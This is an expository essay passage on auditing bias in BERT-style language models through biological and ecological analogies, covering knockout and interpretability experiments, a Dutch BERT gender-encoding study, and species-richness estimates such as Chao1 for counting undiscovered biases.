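| Function | How does it help the bird survive and breed? | Why do people go on using a model that has it? |
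| Evolution | Which ancestors sang, and how? | What did the tool take over from earlier models? |

Most research on bias in BERT concerns mechanism and development, and Rahwan and colleagues saw the same imbalance across AI research. Function is the least obvious of the four, since a network has no offspring. Rahwan and colleagues use "function" for whatever leads people to copy or keep a behaviour. Companies adopted BERT because it was free and did well on their tasks, and they also adopted any bias that didn't lower the accuracy they measured.

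Evolution also works differently in machines, as they acknowledge. An animal inherits from two parents, but a developer can borrow from any model, and one software update can change millions of driverless cars at once. Ancestry is still useful to an auditor, because a bias found in BERT is worth testing for in every tool built on BERT.

Rahwan and colleagues also point out that the people who build AI systems seldom learn experimental methods or sampling. Some of the weaker results on bias support this. Monarch and Morrison counted male-leaning nouns without correcting for BERT's general preference for "his", and Pan and colleagues tested many associations without allowing for chance findings. Bohannon was right to the extent that auditors need what biology students learn about controls and samples, whether or not a network resembles a cell.

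### Anatomy and knockouts

BERT became something like the fruit fly of language-model research because it was small and public, so many groups could study the same model. Researchers nicknamed this work BERTology. One of its main findings is that lower layers mostly capture grammar and the surface of the text, while higher layers capture more of the meaning. In *Is She Even Relevant?*, Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026) describe this rough division as well established. They also cite a 2020 study by Liang and colleagues, who tried to remove gender bias from separate parts of BERT. Changing a single attention head had very little effect, while changing layers 7 to 10 had the largest effect.

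Copies of BERT trained with different random seeds differ from one another, as individual fruit flies do, so a finding about the widely downloaded copy may not hold for the others.

In a knockout experiment, a biologist disables one gene and sees what the animal can no longer do. Switching off neurons in BERT to lower its stereotype score is the same procedure. Mediation analysis is a gentler version that replaces a component's value instead of deleting the component.

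Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced the internal steps by which the chat model Claude 3.5 Haiku reached its answers. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active before it answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced these with features for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento".

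Joshua Batson, who co-wrote the paper, says in Will Douglas Heaven's article *The new biologists* (MIT Technology Review, January 2026) that language models are grown or evolved, not built. A learning algorithm sets nearly all their parameters, which Heaven compares to making a tree grow in a certain shape without control over each branch. Batson calls tracing signals through a model "very much a biological type of analysis" and says it is "not like math or physics".

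In one experiment described in the article, Anthropic's researchers found that Claude uses one mechanism to answer that bananas are yellow and another to judge that the statement "Bananas are yellow" is true. Batson compares a model that contradicts itself to a book that recommends pizza on one page and pasta on another, where it makes no sense to ask what the book really thinks. RoBERTa's favourable adjectives for "Black" people and its insulting ones for speakers of African American English may likewise come from separate mechanisms. If so, a model has no single true level of bias for a test to measure, and finding no bias on one test is weak evidence that another test will find none.

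Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, was less enthusiastic. Nanda told Heaven that the hope of fully explaining these models had faded ("I don't think it has gone super well"), and objected that Anthropic was learning about sparse autoencoders, which stand in for its models, and not about the models people use. This objection is fair when a description rests only on the stand-in, but weaker when researchers also alter the original model and get the effect they predicted, as in the Dallas example.

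### Following a model as it learns

Klein and colleagues could keep working copies of a language model from every stage of its training, which an embryologist watching an embryo develop can't do. They trained a Dutch BERT from scratch on 508 books (about 26 million words) and saved versions of it over 100 epochs, or passes through the training text. From each version they took the vectors of words with an obvious gender, such as "vader" (father) and "moeder" (mother), and trained a simple classifier to separate male from female. They tested it on words it had not trained on.

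The classifier's accuracy started at about 50%, no better than guessing. It passed 68% by the end of the second epoch and levelled off just above 92% after about epoch 20.

The model's general ability to guess hidden words also improved suddenly between epochs 16 and 20, so gender probably became clear around epoch 20 because the model was getting better at Dutch as a whole. This doesn't show that the model acquired its gender bias then, since telling fathers from mothers is not a stereotype.

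Gender was also spread across the vector. The most informative of its 768 numbers alone gave the classifier an accuracy of 77%, but the classifier still scored above 92% without it. A researcher who removed only that number might have concluded that it had nothing to do with gender. Geneticists have the same difficulty when they knock out a gene and another gene compensates for its loss.

Klein and colleagues then tested whether a sentence can override a stereotype. They wrote 5,148 sentences such as "Zij is een loodgieter" (She is a plumber) and checked whether the vector for the job fell on the male or the female side of the classifier's boundary. They counted the result as correct if it matched the gender of the person in the sentence. They classed a job as stereotypically female if women hold more than half of such jobs in the Netherlands. Some Dutch job titles can take a female ending,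 as in "verpleegster" for a female nurse, while the unmarked title applies to both sexes.

| Person and job title | Job fits the stereotype | Job goes against it |
|---|---|---|
| All sentences | 82.5% | 43.7% |
| Man | 93% | 40% |
| Woman, all titles | 78% | 46% |
| Woman, title with a female ending | 97% | 83% |
| Woman, unmarked title | 60% | 9% |

The pattern is even clearer in how often an unmarked job title fell on the male side, which we can calculate from these figures. Changing the gender of the person in the sentence made almost no difference. For jobs held mostly by men, the title fell on the male side 93% of the time when the sentence was about a man and 91% when it was about a woman. For jobs held mostly by women, the rate was 40% in both cases.

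Grammar partly explains this, because the unmarked titles were historically male. But it doesn't easily explain why the unmarked titles of women's jobs fell on the male side much less often. That difference looks like a stereotype learned from the books.

The test records only which side of the boundary a vector is on, so it would miss a small shift in the right direction. The model may also keep the information in the vector for "she", where a tool that resolves pronouns could still find it. The Dutch model was trained on less than a hundredth as much text as the original BERT, so a better-trained model might make more use of context.

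### Estimating how many biases are left

An ecologist who has caught 40 species of beetle in a forest can be fairly sure that there are more, and can roughly estimate how many from the rare ones in the catch. The more species that have turned up only once, the more have probably been missed. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes how Efron and Thisted applied this reasoning to Shakespeare. They treated his known works as a sample of his vocabulary and estimated that he knew at least 35,000 words that don't appear in them.

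A widely used formula, Chao1, needs only two counts besides the number of species found:

estimated minimum = S + f₁² / (2 × f₂)

Here S is the number of species found, f₁ the number seen exactly once and f₂ the number seen exactly twice. Suppose a search has found 40 biases, 12 of them once and 6 twice. Then f₁² / (2 × f₂) = 144 / 12 = 12, so at least 12 biases have not been found and the total is at least 52. The result is a minimum because even many extremely rare biases would barely affect the two counts.

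A related formula, the Good–Turing estimate, gives the chance that the next find will be something new. It divides f₁ by the total number of finds. If the 40 biases turned up 200 times in all, the chance is 12 / 200, or 6%. Auditors may find this more useful than an estimate of the total number of biases, because it helps them decide when to stop.

Böhme (2018) applied these methods to software testing in *STADS*. Testers often use a fuzzer, a program that feeds generated inputs to another program to try to make it fail. A week without a failure doesn't prove that the software is sound, but the rate at which the fuzzer still finds new behaviour indicates how much risk is left. Böhme ran a popular fuzzer on six open-source programs for a total of 8.2 months, and the estimates were reasonably accurate. This is encouraging because that fuzzer builds new inputs from earlier ones that triggered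 new behaviour, rather than sampling at random.

*An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) tests a similar estimate on simulated faults. On average, the estimate never understated the risk from undiscovered faults, but could overstate it. Even when the sample included all 20 simulated faults, the estimate stayed slightly above zero, because any fault seen only once counts as evidence of undiscovered ones.

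Nobody seems to have applied these methods to bias in language models. In the closest work, *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) estimates how many different meanings a model's answers to one question could have, and *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) estimates how many theorems a model has learned.

One obstacle is deciding what counts as a single bias. Ecologists have a similar problem, and argue about where one species ends and another begins. Six of the hiring concepts that Arcuschin and colleagues' software reported were versions of gender. If six of the 12 biases seen once in the example are rewordings of common ones, the auditor has found only 34 biases, and the estimate of how many are missing drops from 12 to 3. Chance findings cause a similar error, which ecologists avoid because a beetle caught in a trap certainly exists. A fluke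 seldom turns up twice, so it adds to the number of biases seen once and inflates the estimate.

The formulas also assume that each find is a random draw from everything there is to find. Suppose an auditor runs the same software five times and the language model proposes the same few concepts each time. No bias then turns up just once, so Chao1 estimates that none are missing, even though the model is only repeating the same concepts. Böhme's estimates likewise cover only what the fuzzer can reach. Published research isn't a random sample either, because researchers tend to study biases that others have already studied.

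Public red-teaming probably comes closest to meeting the conditions. If several hundred people test a tool separately, the organisers can count how many of them report each bias. Chao1 would then give a rough minimum for the number of biases that more people of the same kind would find. This estimate would not cover biases that none of them could recognise.

### An easier specimen than a cell

In most respects a network is much easier to study than a cell, because researchers can copy it, rerun it and read every number in it. In March 2025 Batson told Fortune (2025) that within a year or two researchers would know more about how these models think than about how people think, because "we can just do all the experiments we want". Nanda's comments less than a year later suggest that progress has been slower than he expected.

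Researchers can even try to build the equivalent of a simpler organism. Dan Mossing of OpenAI told Heaven that a team there is working on a language model that would be easier to understand, though it would be much less efficient and the project might not work out.

Complete access to a system may still not be enough to explain it. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a chip used in early Apple, Commodore and Atari machines. They had a full wiring diagram of its 3,510 transistors and a simulation accurate enough to run Atari games. Engineers know how this chip works, so Jonas and Kording could check whether the methods led to the right explanation.

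They disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether the chip could still start three games. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The other 385 mattered for only one or two games. Each of these does a small part of some general operation, such as adding two numbers, that those games happened to need while starting. A researcher who knew nothing about chips might wrongly conclude that a transistor needed only for Donkey Kong was specialised for that game, and announce the discovery of a "Donkey Kong transistor".

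They also found transistors whose activity closely followed the brightness of the last pixel drawn on the screen, although the transistors had no direct role in setting it. The methods detected some real features, such as the chip's clock signal, but they didn't reveal that the chip works by fetching instructions from memory and carrying them out one after another.

The "bias neurons" that Liu and colleagues found in BERT could be misleading in the same way. The neurons found for one pair of groups were almost entirely different from those found for another, as we would expect if each neuron helps to predict particular words and none is specialised for prejudice. But switching the neurons off also reduced bias on StereoSet, whereas Jonas and Kording doubted that their own results would carry over to another game.

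Jonas and Kording wanted to know how the chip computes, which is more than an auditor needs. An auditor wants to know how a tool will treat people and which change would fix it. Their experiment did correctly identify which transistors the chip needs to start Donkey Kong. They recommend testing methods on systems that people already understand, much as auditors test a search on a planted bias.

Biologists have not fully explained cells either. *A dynamical perspective*, a review of gene regulation in single cells, compares its field to the microprocessor study. Researchers have learned a great deal about development and disease, but they often still cannot explain the mechanism satisfactorily. Even a team with all of a biologist's skills might therefore fail to explain a tool like Bohannon's.

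### Looking for laws instead

Some researchers prefer to borrow from physics. The essay *Interpretability through two lenses* agrees that language models are grown, "like a sourdough starter or a bonsai", but recommends complementing the biological study of one model's parts with a search for simple principles that hold across many models.

Research on bias already contains hints of such regularities. For example, the gender associations of jobs in both GloVe and BERT roughly follow the share of workers in each job who are women. If someone found a law that predicted a model's biases from word counts in its training text, auditors could work out which names to test before running the model.

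Nobody has found such a law, and the differences between copies of BERT suggest that it could not be exact. It might still hold across many copies, as the gas laws hold without predicting what any single molecule will do. But a company that screens résumés uses one particular copy and needs to know what that copy does.
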